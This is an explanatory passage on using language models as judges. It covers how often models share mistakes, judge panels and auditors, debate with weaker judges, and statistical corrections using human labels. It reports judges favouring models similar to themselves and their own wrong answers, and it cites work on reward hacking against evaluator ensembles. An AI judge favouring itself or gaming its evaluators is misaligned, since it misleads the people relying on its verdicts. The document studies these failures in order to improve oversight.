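| Correct answers passed, out of 700 | 560 | 650 |
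| Wrong answers passed, out of 300 | 20 | 90 |
| Model's score (true score 70%) | 58% | 74% |
| Share of verdicts that are right | 84% | 86% |

Both judges are wrong on 200 questions. The second makes 150 of those mistakes on questions the model also gets wrong, so only 50 cause it to misjudge correct answers. Its verdicts therefore match the truth slightly more often, although it misses more than four times as many wrong answers.

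### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models give the same wrong answer, using data from more than 350 models. On Helm, a leaderboard from Stanford, 71 models had answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions had ten options, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

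Some of this overlap comes from the questions, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others, to people as well as models. A judge that also mistakes the tempting option for the right one still marks that wrong answer correct.

The researchers then looked at which pairs overlapped most. On Helm, having the same developer added only 2 points to the 60%, and accuracy mattered far more. Their equation predicts that two models from different developers, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, share about 74% of their joint mistakes. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a shared developer added 7 points, a shared architecture 8, and the same increase in accuracy only 5. A strong judge is wrong less often than a weak one, so it may still pass fewer wrong answers in total, but its mistakes are more likely to match those of a strong model.

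When Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published link between them. Comparing models' wrong answers can therefore reveal a relationship that checking who developed them would not.

### Measuring how alike two models are

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure of similarity called CAPA, or chance adjusted probabilistic agreement:

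κₚ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the probability that the two models choose the same option, averaged over the questions. For one question, it is the sum over the options of p₁(o) × p₂(o), the probabilities that the two models give option o. The other term, c_exp, is the agreement expected from independent models that are equally accurate:

c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (m − 1)

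Each a is the average probability that a model assigns to the correct option, and m is the number of options. The measure resembles Cohen's kappa, but its chance term depends on accuracy, so two models do not count as similar just because both are usually right. A value of 0 means the models agree no more than they would if their answers were independent.

In the invented example, c_exp is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2/3 = 0.58. The first judge matches the model on 58% of questions, so κₚ is 0. The second matches it on 74%, so κₚ is (0.74 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.38.

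Goel and colleagues had nine judges from the Qwen 2.5, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Ministral families mark free-text answers from 39 models, without reference answers. Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama had scored higher (51% against 41%) on multiple-choice versions of the questions, where the right answers were known. All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy, with partial correlations from 0.35 to 0.65. The researchers call this affinity bias, after recruiters who prefer candidates like themselves. Shared mistakes could produce the same pattern without any such preference, because a judge that makes the same mistakes as a model will pass more of its wrong answers.

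In *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), judges accepted more wrong answers from models whose answers resembled their own, including models from other families. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models judge the same set of wrong answers to questions about medical images, without knowing which model wrote each one. After adjustments for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's mistakes were, all six had higher odds of accepting their own wrong answers than other models', by a factor of 2.3 to 8.5. At those odds, a judge that accepts 20% of other models' wrong answers would accept between 37% and 68% of its own.

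Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The models' mistakes were more alike in the more accurate groups, and question difficulty explained little of this trend. All the models date from early 2025 or before.

### Nine judges, about two votes

A common remedy is to have several judges vote. If each is right more often than not and their mistakes are independent, the majority vote becomes more accurate as the panel grows, a result the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785.

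In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested whether this works for language models, using nine judges from seven families: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. In the main test, MNLI, each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. One hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common label counted as correct.

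The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. For nine judges, the formula for effective sample size, with judges in place of questions, gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 effective votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

| Test | Effective votes | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge | Expected if independent |
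|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI (same task, other sentences) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI (choose the likelier explanation) | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench (choose the better answer) | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, all nine judges agreed on a label for 319 pairs, and 9.1% of those labels were wrong. If the judges' errors were independent, about 0.02% would be wrong, so a unanimous verdict is much weaker evidence than it looks.

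Kohli tried several remedies. Rewording the prompt and raising the temperature changed almost nothing. Step-by-step reasoning raised the correlation to 0.456. Weighting the votes by accuracy, or by a standard method for combining unreliable labellers, closed at most 11% of the gap to independence. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective votes to 1.93. Each of the three most correlated pairs joined judges from different families, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation (0.60).

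Ambiguous sentences account for only part of the correlation. Ten human labels on MNLI amounted to only 5.8 effective votes, so people also went against the majority on the same pairs. But on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges still amounted to only 2.67 effective votes, and they had the fewest effective votes on RewardBench, where the answers are clearer.

Comparing the panel with the best single judge also somewhat understates the panel's value, because a team needs human labels to find that judge. The nine judges averaged 67.5% accuracy on the MNLI pairs, so a team that would otherwise pick one at random gains about 4.5 percentage points on average by using all nine.

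Even with 32 judges on the same three sets of sentences, Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, again found only 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes. They raised accuracy slightly, by 0.1 to 1.1 points, by starting with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replacing at most two members with less accurate judges that made different mistakes. This helped because the judges they removed had mostly duplicated one another.

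### When a panel or a second judge helps

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) makes the case for panels. It compares GPT-4 with a panel of three smaller judges (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5) on factual questions. The table shows each judge's kappa with human verdicts.

| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |
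| Best single member | 0.749 | 0.902 | 0.873 |
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |

The panel beat GPT-4 at less than a seventh of the cost, but it performed about the same as its best member. GPT-4 did worse partly because of its instructions. Telling it not to "overthink" raised its kappa on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725.

These judges had a reference answer and only had to decide whether the reply contained it, so a factual error they shared could have little effect on their grades. Their remaining errors came from individual biases, such as leniency or a preference for their own answers, which partly cancel in a vote. Across seven or more evaluated models on HotpotQA, the differences between the panel's scores and the human scores had a standard deviation of 2.2 points, compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5 alone. A panel is therefore useful for reducing favouritism when reference answers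 are available, but without them it cannot reliably show whether an answer is true.

Another option is to have a second model, the auditor, read the first judge's reasoning and give the final verdict. Wang, Lou and colleagues tried this in *Chain-of-Models* (July 2026), with Qwen2.5-72B as the first judge. They added a misleading cue, such as "the majority of respondents chose Option B", to multiple-choice questions. The table shows the share of correct final answers for three of the five auditors from other model families, each tested on 200 questions per cue.

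| Auditor | Majority opinion | Expert opinion | Irrelevant remark | User's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 66.5% | 95.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-4o | 88.7% | 82.8% | 94.0% | 64.0% |
| GLM-5 | 57.5% | 71.5% | 93.0% | 89.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 40.0% | 50.0% | 80.5% | 71.5% |

Choosing an auditor from another model family was not enough to ensure better results. Averaged over the four cues, only GPT-4o gave much better results than having no auditor, and Kimi-K2.5 gave far worse ones. Yet Kimi-K2.5 was the most accurate model when it answered the questions alone, averaging 88.6%. A model that resists a cue itself can evidently still accept another model's argument for the wrong option.

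Wang and colleagues got the best results, 88.4%, by using a trial with known answers to choose an auditor for each type of cue. Using GPT-4o as the auditor for every type reached 82.4%. A team that is free to change its judge could have done about as well by replacing Qwen2.5-72B with Kimi-K2.5. Auditing makes most sense when the first judge cannot be replaced, the likely bias is known, and a trial shows that the auditor corrects it, but it does not help when both models have the same fact wrong.

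### Whether a different kind of judge makes different mistakes

*Decision models*, a newer kind of judge, return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no text. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared two of them, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. All five judged the same 5,003 pairs of a text and a criterion, which people had also judged.

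The decision models were often about as accurate as the language models, which cost 16 to 357 times as much. The two kinds of model also made the same mistakes. The researchers checked the three language models' verdicts on Jev's 84 most confident mistakes on graded criteria. Of those 252 verdicts, 96.0% repeated Jev's wrong answer. Independent mistakes would have produced an estimated 50.3%, based on how often each language model gave that same wrong answer on other texts with the same criterion and human label. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive models from the same three developers repeated Jev's wrong answers in 94.8% of verdicts and the Decider's in 79.8%.

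Some of these may not be real mistakes. Several people had rated 72 of the items on which Jev made confident errors, and they disagreed with each other on 62 of them. The raters may also have followed conventions that the judges were not given.

The overlap limits how much a team can gain by combining the two kinds of judge. A team could keep the decision model's confident verdicts and send the rest to a language model. With the three cheaper language models, this never beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points, even with the confidence cut-off chosen in hindsight, so the main benefit is saving money.

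The Decider is a retrained version of Qwen3.8-27B, so it differs from an ordinary language model mainly in its output. There is little evidence about the effect of architecture itself. The 8 points that Kim and colleagues found for a shared architecture may partly reflect shared training, since models with the same architecture are often derived from one another. A preliminary analysis by Goel and colleagues suggests that Mamba models, which replace the transformer's main mechanism, may not add much variety. The study of diffusion judges by Casu and colleagues is also inconclusive on this, because it tested error-finding only on planted fallacies.

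A judge with a different architecture is therefore worth trying, but no one has shown that this makes its mistakes much more independent of the model's. A direct test would train two architectures on the same text, and one architecture on two different collections of text, then compare how much the mistakes overlap within each pair.

### Why agreement cannot reveal a shared mistake

Judges can agree closely and still all err in the same direction. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used a jury of Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1 to score diagnoses. The three agreed so closely that using their mean or their median made little difference, yet the jury was consistently stricter than panels of doctors. The researchers could detect this only because they had 300 scores from those panels.

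Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, proved that judges' scores alone cannot expose such an error. Leaving out each judge's constant strictness, write judge j's score as

r_j = q + e_j

where q is the true quality and e_j is the judge's error. Adding any amount h to the quality and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves all the scores unchanged. If three judges give an answer 8, its quality may be 8, or it may be 6 with every judge 2 points too generous. Disagreement shows only the errors that differ between judges.

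Checking the panel against one stronger model does not fully solve the problem of shared errors, because an error by that model looks exactly like one shared by the whole panel. Afrin and Shihab recommend two outside measures that work differently, such as an exact checking program and a separate judge.

Researchers have also looked for signs of shared mistakes inside the models. In November 2026, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open models from five families judge whether claims were true. They compared the models' stated verdicts with those of *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while processing a claim. If two judges accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the false claims, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

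p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Probes lowered this share from 13.3% to 9.1%, almost entirely because they were more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated as those of the stated verdicts.

The formula also shows why pairing models from different families helped so little. With one type of probe, this lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. If two judges each accepted 20% of false claims, a rate chosen for illustration, that drop would reduce their shared errors from 9.8% to 8.2%. Halving both error rates while keeping the correlation at 0.36 would reduce them to 4.2%. In the real data, shared errors fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with that type of probe and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with the other.

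Gorbett and colleagues offer one check for shared mistakes that needs no labels. It gives two judges a claim and its opposite, such as "1900 was a leap year" and "1900 was not a leap year". If both judges accept both claims, they share at least one mistake. If both accept the first and reject the second, they are also both wrong, but without labels their verdicts look the same as those of two correct judges. The check therefore gives only a minimum for the number of mistakes the judges share.

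They also trained a detector on the activations of both models to find false claims among those that both accepted. It scored 0.82 on the kind of data it was trained on, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking, but only 0.64 to 0.66 on new kinds of data. A detector that used only the better single model did slightly better. A probe trained to recognise true claims scored 0.90 on familiar data. In practice, a more accurate judge is therefore the better option. The detector also needs access to activations, which developers of closed models do not usually give.

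### Judges weaker than the model they mark

A judge that grades answers against its own cannot properly credit a more accurate model. If the judge is right on 60% of questions, a perfect model scores 60%. Kim and colleagues saw this pattern when they used each developer's best model as a judge. These judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same developer, and underrated stronger ones.

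But checking an answer can be easier than finding it, and a critic may help a weak judge by pointing out an error. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested this on programming problems and visual logic puzzles with known answers. In the basic setup, a strong model solves a problem and argues for its solution, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct. In the debate, a second copy of the strong model also says whether it agrees and why.

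The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. The last two columns show how often, in a review of correct verdicts, the judge had worked through the problem itself.

| Strong model and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
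| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

With a simpler prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pair was 7.3 points. In the three pairs that gained, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked the critique. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to repeat the critique without checking it. Because both conditions were missing in the same pairs, the study cannot show whether either one alone would be enough.

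One critique was enough. In the pairs that gained, further rounds of argument left 94% to 99% of the verdicts unchanged. Having a second model argue for its own solution did not help, so the benefit came from criticism, not just from more text.

The critic was the same model as the solver, but it still found many faults. Shared mistakes did affect it, though, since it had usually endorsed a bad solution when it was wrong. All five judges also came from the same developer as the solver, so it is unknown whether a critic from another developer would catch more. Earlier debate experiments gave mixed results, with clearer gains when the debaters could quote a text that the judge could not see.

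### What only outside checks can supply

When the model and the judge make the same mistake, a test can catch it only by using evidence that comes from neither of them. For the question about February 1900, a program that subtracts the two dates with a standard calendar library returns 28, whatever answer the judge gives.

Running code can show what a program does on particular inputs, so *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) used the results of running database queries to test juries that accept an answer only if every member agrees. But tests can also be wrong. While reading debate transcripts, Elasky and colleagues found programming problems whose tests did not match their instructions. A tool can also contain the same error it is being used to check for. For example, Microsoft Excel treats 1900 as a leap year and gives its February 29 days, for compatibility with an older spreadsheet program.

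A proof checker such as Lean verifies every step of a formal proof, so the grade doesn't depend on whether a judge finds the argument convincing. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original question.

Sources can help a judge check facts that a program cannot compute. The judge should receive the relevant passage itself, because a citation in the answer may be invented. The judge can then rely on the passage instead of its memory, although it can still misread the passage and the source can be wrong.

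People must judge what a user needs and whether an expert would accept an answer. But they can share a model's mistakes, because models learn common misconceptions from human writing. Specialists who decide before they see the judge model's verdict are the safest choice.

These checks are often too expensive to run on a whole test, but a small set of checked answers is enough to choose judges based on the mistakes they make. The sizes below are rules of thumb.

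1. **Collect real mistakes.** Find about 200 wrong answers that the evaluated models gave, and confirm with an outside check that they are wrong.
2. **Compare the candidates.** Have every candidate judge mark these answers, mixed with correct ones. Prefer the judge that passes the fewest wrong answers without failing many correct ones, even if a rival comes from a more distant family. If it passes 15% of 200 wrong answers, the 95% margin is about 5 points.
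3. **Pick a second judge for what the first one misses.** In an invented example, judge A passes 30 of 100 wrong answers. Judge B passes 20, all of them among A's 30, and judge C passes 30, of which 9 are among A's. If an answer must satisfy both judges, A and B together let 20 through, while A and C let through only 9. C is the better partner, although B is the better judge. Check how many correct answers each pair fails as well.
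4. **Check some of the unanimous passes.** Teams usually send disagreements to people, but shared mistakes are among the answers that every judge passed. Draw a random sample of those too. If 100 turn out to be correct, the true error rate among them is probably below 3%.

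## Checking the judge against human labels and correcting the score

Outside checks can settle some answers. For the rest, people can label a sample of the answers the judge has scored. A team can use this *calibration sample* to estimate how often the judge is wrong and correct the score for it.

### Drawing the sample

The sample should contain real answers from every evaluated model, because a judge may be more lenient with some models than with others. It also needs enough wrong answers to estimate how often the judge passes them. If a model is right 95% of the time, 200 random answers will include only about 10 wrong ones. If the judge passes 6 of those 10, the 95% confidence interval for its false-pass rate is about 31% to 83%. Bloom used 40 hand-scored transcripts to help choose a judge, but that was too few to estimate the judge's error rates for each of 12 behaviours.

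Nobody knows which answers are wrong until someone labels them, so evaluators may choose to label extra answers that the judge marked incorrect. For *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, a person labelled 200 answers, 20 per model on each of two benchmarks. Half had been marked correct by the judge and half incorrect, so both verdicts were checked equally. Error rates from a balanced sample need to be weighted by how often the judge gives each verdict, as this invented example shows.

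| | Judge passed | Judge failed |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 900 | 100 |
| Labelled answers | 100 | 100 |
| Labelled answers that are wrong | 5 | 60 |
| Estimated wrong answers in the whole set | 45 | 60 |

The labelled answers alone suggest a false-pass rate of 5 out of 65, or 8%. But each labelled pass stands for nine answers and each labelled fail for one. With those weights, the rate is 45 out of 105, or 43%.

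### Measuring disagreement between people

At least two people should label each answer independently, without seeing the judge's verdict or the model's name. Their agreement shows how reliable the labels are.

*Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) tests whether models give way when someone attacks their beliefs. It compared a judge with human labels on 152 answers, drawn from all the models and outcomes. Two people both labelled 30 of these answers. Their kappa with each other on whether the model gave way was 0.395, and the judge's kappa with people on the same answers was 0.405 to 0.469. The paper concludes that most errors come from unclear cases and not from the judge. That is plausible, but with only 30 answers, the true kappa between the two people could easily be 0.1 or 0.7.

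Models can agree with one another much more than people do. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a pilot study in astronomy, two people had a kappa of 0.17, while two leading models from different developers reached 0.60. A team that measured only the models' agreement would have thought the labels were reliable. The paper recommends using fewer categories, writing the criteria as checkable conditions, and measuring human agreement before testing any judge.

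Clearer criteria do not guarantee a better judge. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that when Claude Opus 5.5 clarified rubrics without seeing human labels, five judges agreed more with one another but not more with people.

Looking at what people disagree about also helps. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners marked answers to the Thai bar exam and gave one answer scores of 1, 7 and 8. The examiner who gave it 1 treated a missing section of the law as decisive. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4 Pro gave the same answer 5.5 or 6, close to the human average of 5.3, although no examiner gave it a middling score. Using the average as the label would have made the models look accurate and hidden a dispute about the marking scheme.

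In the diffusion study by Casu and colleagues, 63% of the disagreements between labellers were about whether a pair was a tie. When both labellers picked a winner, their average kappa was 0.68. Clearer rules for ties would probably have helped more than extra labellers. The team also left out a sixth labeller who agreed less with the others, which raised the measured agreement whether or not that person was wrong.

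If discussion or a third labeller cannot settle some answers, the team can calculate the score twice, counting them first as correct and then as wrong.

### Why high agreement can hide a lenient judge

Suppose that 950 of a model's 1,000 answers are correct, and the judge passes 940 of those and 30 of the 50 wrong ones. Its false-pass rate is 60%, but it still agrees with people on 960 answers (940 passes and 20 fails), or 96%. A judge that passed every answer would agree with them on 95%.

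The judge's leniency raises this model's score only slightly, from 95% to 97%. If the judge made errors at the same rates on a model that is right half the time, that model would score about 79%. The measured gap between the two models would then be about 18 points, when the real gap is 45.

A judge can also make a score too low. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge agreed with people on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers to legal questions. People marked 72% of the answers correct. The judge failed 15% of those and passed only 3% of the wrong ones, so GPT-4o scored 62% instead of 72%.

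Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) show in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if a judge agrees with people on a share r of the answers, its score for a model can be too high or too low by up to 1 − r. Agreement alone therefore guarantees that the judge ranks two models correctly only if their scores differ by more than 2(1 − r). At 96% agreement, that is 8 percentage points, more than the gap between many leading models.

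### Deriving the correction

The correction reverses the score formula from the fluency test. With p for the true share of correct answers, q for the share that the judge passes, and t and f again for the true-pass and false-pass rates, that formula is

q = pt + (1 − p)f = f + p(t − f)

Subtracting f and dividing by t − f gives the correction:

p = (q − f) / (t − f)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to judges. The formula requires t to be larger than f. If the two are equal, the judge passes correct and wrong answers equally often, so its verdicts carry no information about which answers are correct.

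The invented plain and polished models from the fluency test illustrate the formula's effect. The judge gave them 67.5% and 74.7%, which ranked them in the wrong order.

| | Plain model | Polished model |
|---|---|---|
| True-pass and false-pass rates | 90%, 15% | 96%, 35% |
| Judged score | 67.5% | 74.7% |
| Corrected with the model's own rates | 70% | 65% |
| Corrected with pooled rates (93%, 25%) | 62.5% | 73% |

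The corrected score is (0.675 − 0.15) / (0.90 − 0.15) = 0.70 for the plain model and (0.747 − 0.35) / (0.96 − 0.35) = 0.65 for the polished one. Both match the true scores.

Pooled rates leave the ranking wrong, and they always will. If two models share the same t and f, the difference between their corrected scores is

p₁ − p₂ = (q₁ − q₂) / (t − f)

Since t − f is positive and less than 1 for an imperfect judge, the correction keeps the models in the same order and widens the gap between them. Here the polished model's false lead grows from about 7 points to more than 10.

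### A real case of shared rates

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found the same problem with real models. Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B judged answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to MMLU-Pro questions, which have answer keys, so the true scores are known. The table shows Gemma 3's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge. The method in the last row, which also uses labels for each model, is explained below.

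| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Judged scores | −4.6 | −12.7 |
| Correction with shared rates | −8.9 | −33.0 |
| Correction with each model's own rates | −3.7 | −0.2 |
| Prediction-powered inference | −0.9 | +14.9 |

In biology, t − f was 0.38 for Qwen but only 0.09 for Gemma 3, so the judge barely distinguished Gemma 3's correct answers from its wrong ones. Dividing −12.7 by 0.38 gives about −33, the false lead in the third row. With each model's own rates, the result was no longer confidently wrong, but the 95% interval ran from −64 to +53 points, too wide to show which model was better. Prediction-powered inference identified the right winner but exaggerated its lead.

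Fiedler recommends reporting t − f for each model, along with the difference between models and its margin of error. A difference clearly above or below zero rules out shared rates, but an interval that includes zero does not justify using them. In mathematics, the interval included zero, and shared rates still gave a clear lead to the wrong model.

### What a small sample costs

Estimates of t and f from a small sample are uncertain, and the correction magnifies that uncertainty. In the polished example, suppose f = 0.35 comes from 50 wrong answers. Its standard error is √(0.35 × 0.65 / 50), or 6.75 points. A one-point error in f changes the corrected score by (1 − p)/(t − f) = 0.35/0.61, or 0.574 points. Uncertainty in the false-pass rate alone therefore adds a standard error of 6.75 × 0.574, or about 3.9 points.

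Lee and colleagues give the standard error from all three sources:

SE = √( q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² f(1 − f)/m_w + p² t(1 − t)/m_c ) / (t − f)

Here n is the number of judged answers, and m_w and m_c are the numbers of answers that humans labelled wrong and correct. With 1,000 judged answers and human labels for 50 wrong and 100 correct answers, the standard error is 4.9 points, which gives a 95% margin of almost 10 points. With the same labels, an unlimited number of judged answers would lower the standard error only to 4.4 points.

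A better balance of labels helps a little. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten answers of each kind first, and then choosing the rest so that

m_w / m_c ≈ (1/q − 1) √( f / (1 − t) )

For the polished model, this ratio is about 1. Labelling 75 answers of each kind instead of 50 and 100 would reduce the standard error from 4.9 to 4.6 points.

The team could also ignore the judge and have people label 150 random answers. The share they passed would have a standard error of √(0.65 × 0.35 / 150), or about 3.9 points. This is smaller than the corrected score's standard error, with the same amount of human work.

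Lee and colleagues show that a judge that is equally accurate on correct and wrong answers must be right at least 85% of the time before the correction can beat human labels alone, even for a model that is right half the time. The judge must be more accurate still for models that score nearer 0% or 100%. On pairwise votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, none of seven judges met the condition for beating human labels alone, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

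The correction still removed most of the bias on Chatbot Arena. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and six older models, the 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time. The intervals were wide, with margins of about 9 to 13 points.

### Combining judge scores with human labels

*Prediction-powered inference* uses the human labels more efficiently. It starts from the share of labelled answers that people pass, H, and adjusts it with the judge's scores:

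estimate = H + λ(Q − Q_L)

Q_L is the share of the labelled answers that the judge passes, and Q is the share it passes in a large set without labels. If the judge passes fewer of the labelled answers than of the rest, the labelled ones were probably a little harder than usual, and the formula raises the estimate. The weight λ (lambda) controls by how much. The original method sets λ to 1. A refined version, PPI++, chooses the value with the smallest standard error:

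λ = Cov(human, judge) / ( (1 + m/N) Var(judge) )

Here m is the number of labelled answers and N is the number of unlabelled answers. If the judge's verdicts are unrelated to the human labels, λ is 0 and the method uses only those labels.

The correction formula is the formula above with λ = 1/(t − f). In the labelled sample, Q_L = f + H(t − f), so (Q − f)/(t − f) equals H + (Q − Q_L)/(t − f). For an imperfect judge, this λ is always more than 1.

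Suppose people label 150 random answers from the polished model and pass 96 of them (64%). The judge passes 92 of those 96 and 19 of the 54 wrong ones, which is 74% of the 150. It also passes 74.7% of 1,000 other answers. The standard errors below use the true rates of the invented example.

| Method | λ | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0 | 64.0% | 3.9 points |
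| PPI++ | 0.63 | 64.4% | 3.0 points |
| Original prediction-powered inference | 1 | 64.7% | 3.3 points |
| Correction formula | 1.65 | 65.2% | 4.9 points |

The correction formula happens to come closest to the true 65%, but its estimates would vary the most over many samples because it multiplies any chance difference between the two sets by 1.65.

The correction formula does have one advantage over prediction-powered inference, which needs a random sample of the same model's answers, or weights that make up for the difference. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference becomes biased if the labelled sample contains a different share of correct answers, but the correction formula does not, as long as t and f stay the same. A team that deliberately labels extra wrong answers can therefore use the correction formula directly, provided it did not pick them by the judge's verdict.

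### Setting bounds on the judge's errors

With few labels, an estimate of t or f can be far from the true value. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) use a three-step method to limit how far off the estimate can be.

1. Use the human labels to calculate a range for t and another for f. Each is a 75% credible interval, meaning that the rate lies inside it with 75% probability, given the labels and no earlier knowledge. With 19 passes among 54 wrong answers, the range for f is about 28% to 43%.
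2. Write down how probable all the data are for any combination of p, t and f. The data include both the human labels and the verdicts on answers that nobody labelled.
3. Find the combination that makes the data most probable, with t and f restricted to their ranges.

The restriction makes the estimate less variable but can bias it if the true rate lies outside the range. Judging more answers does not remove this bias. When most answers are correct, a wrong limit on t biases the estimate more than a wrong limit on f.

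On toxic comments and unsafe chatbot replies, the method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods, equivalent to having 10% more labels. A second version, which sets separate ranges for groups of answers according to the judge's confidence, reduced it by up to about 30%, equivalent to about 40% more labels. The gains were largest when there were few labels. The main tests used Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, both from 2024, as judges. The theory assumes fixed values of t and f, but the full method calculates ranges for them from the same labels as the score, so the evidence for the full method is experimental.

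### How many labels a judge can save

There is a limit to what any such method can do. Dorner and colleagues presented the theorem at the ICLR conference in 2025. Let b be the evaluated model's true score and A the judge's agreement with the true labels on that model's answers. If

0.5 ≤ A ≤ b

then no unbiased method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half, however many answers the judge scores. The theorem assumes pass-or-fail labels on a random sample.

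The condition is that the judge is no better at judging than the model is at answering. A judge that passed every answer would have an agreement of exactly b, so the theorem covers any judge that does no better than that.

The proof rests on the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and the true labels. The best possible method makes each label worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels, and the condition forces ρ² to be 0.5 or less, which gives the factor of two. In an invented example, a model gets 950 of 1,000 answers right, and the judge fails all 50 wrong answers plus 50 correct ones. Its agreement is 95%, the same as the model's score. Although it catches every mistake, half of its alarms are false, so ρ² is 0.47 and each label is worth at most 1.9.

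The limit is looser when judging is easier than answering. Dorner and colleagues show that the factor can reach 4 if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model it grades. In their experiments on MMLU, an exam-style benchmark, and MT-Bench, the factor stayed below 2 except when leading judges of the time graded the much weaker Llama-2-7B. Letting Llama-3.1-405B give probabilities instead of plain verdicts raised the factor, but it stayed below 2 for models as good as the judge or better. These judges are old, but the theorem holds for any model, and also for human labellers who are less accurate than the experts they stand in for.

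The condition doesn't apply to the plain and polished models, because the judge agrees with people on 89% of the plain model's answers and 85% of the polished model's. Even so, using the judge saves about half the labels. Confirming the plain model's five-point lead, with a 95% margin of five points, would take about 670 labels per model without the judge and about 340 with it. Giving both models the same questions could reduce the number of labels needed in either case.

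### Judges that cannot answer the question

A judge can be much more reliable on some questions than on others, which an average error rate doesn't show. For *No Free Labels*, Krumdick and colleagues (2025) corrected the wrong reference answers in MT-Bench and wrote BFF-Bench, a set of 160 business and finance questions with reference answers by experts. They found that a judge's verdicts on correctness matched people's much better when the judge could answer the question itself. A judge is therefore least reliable on questions it can't answer, which are also the ones where a team most needs help.

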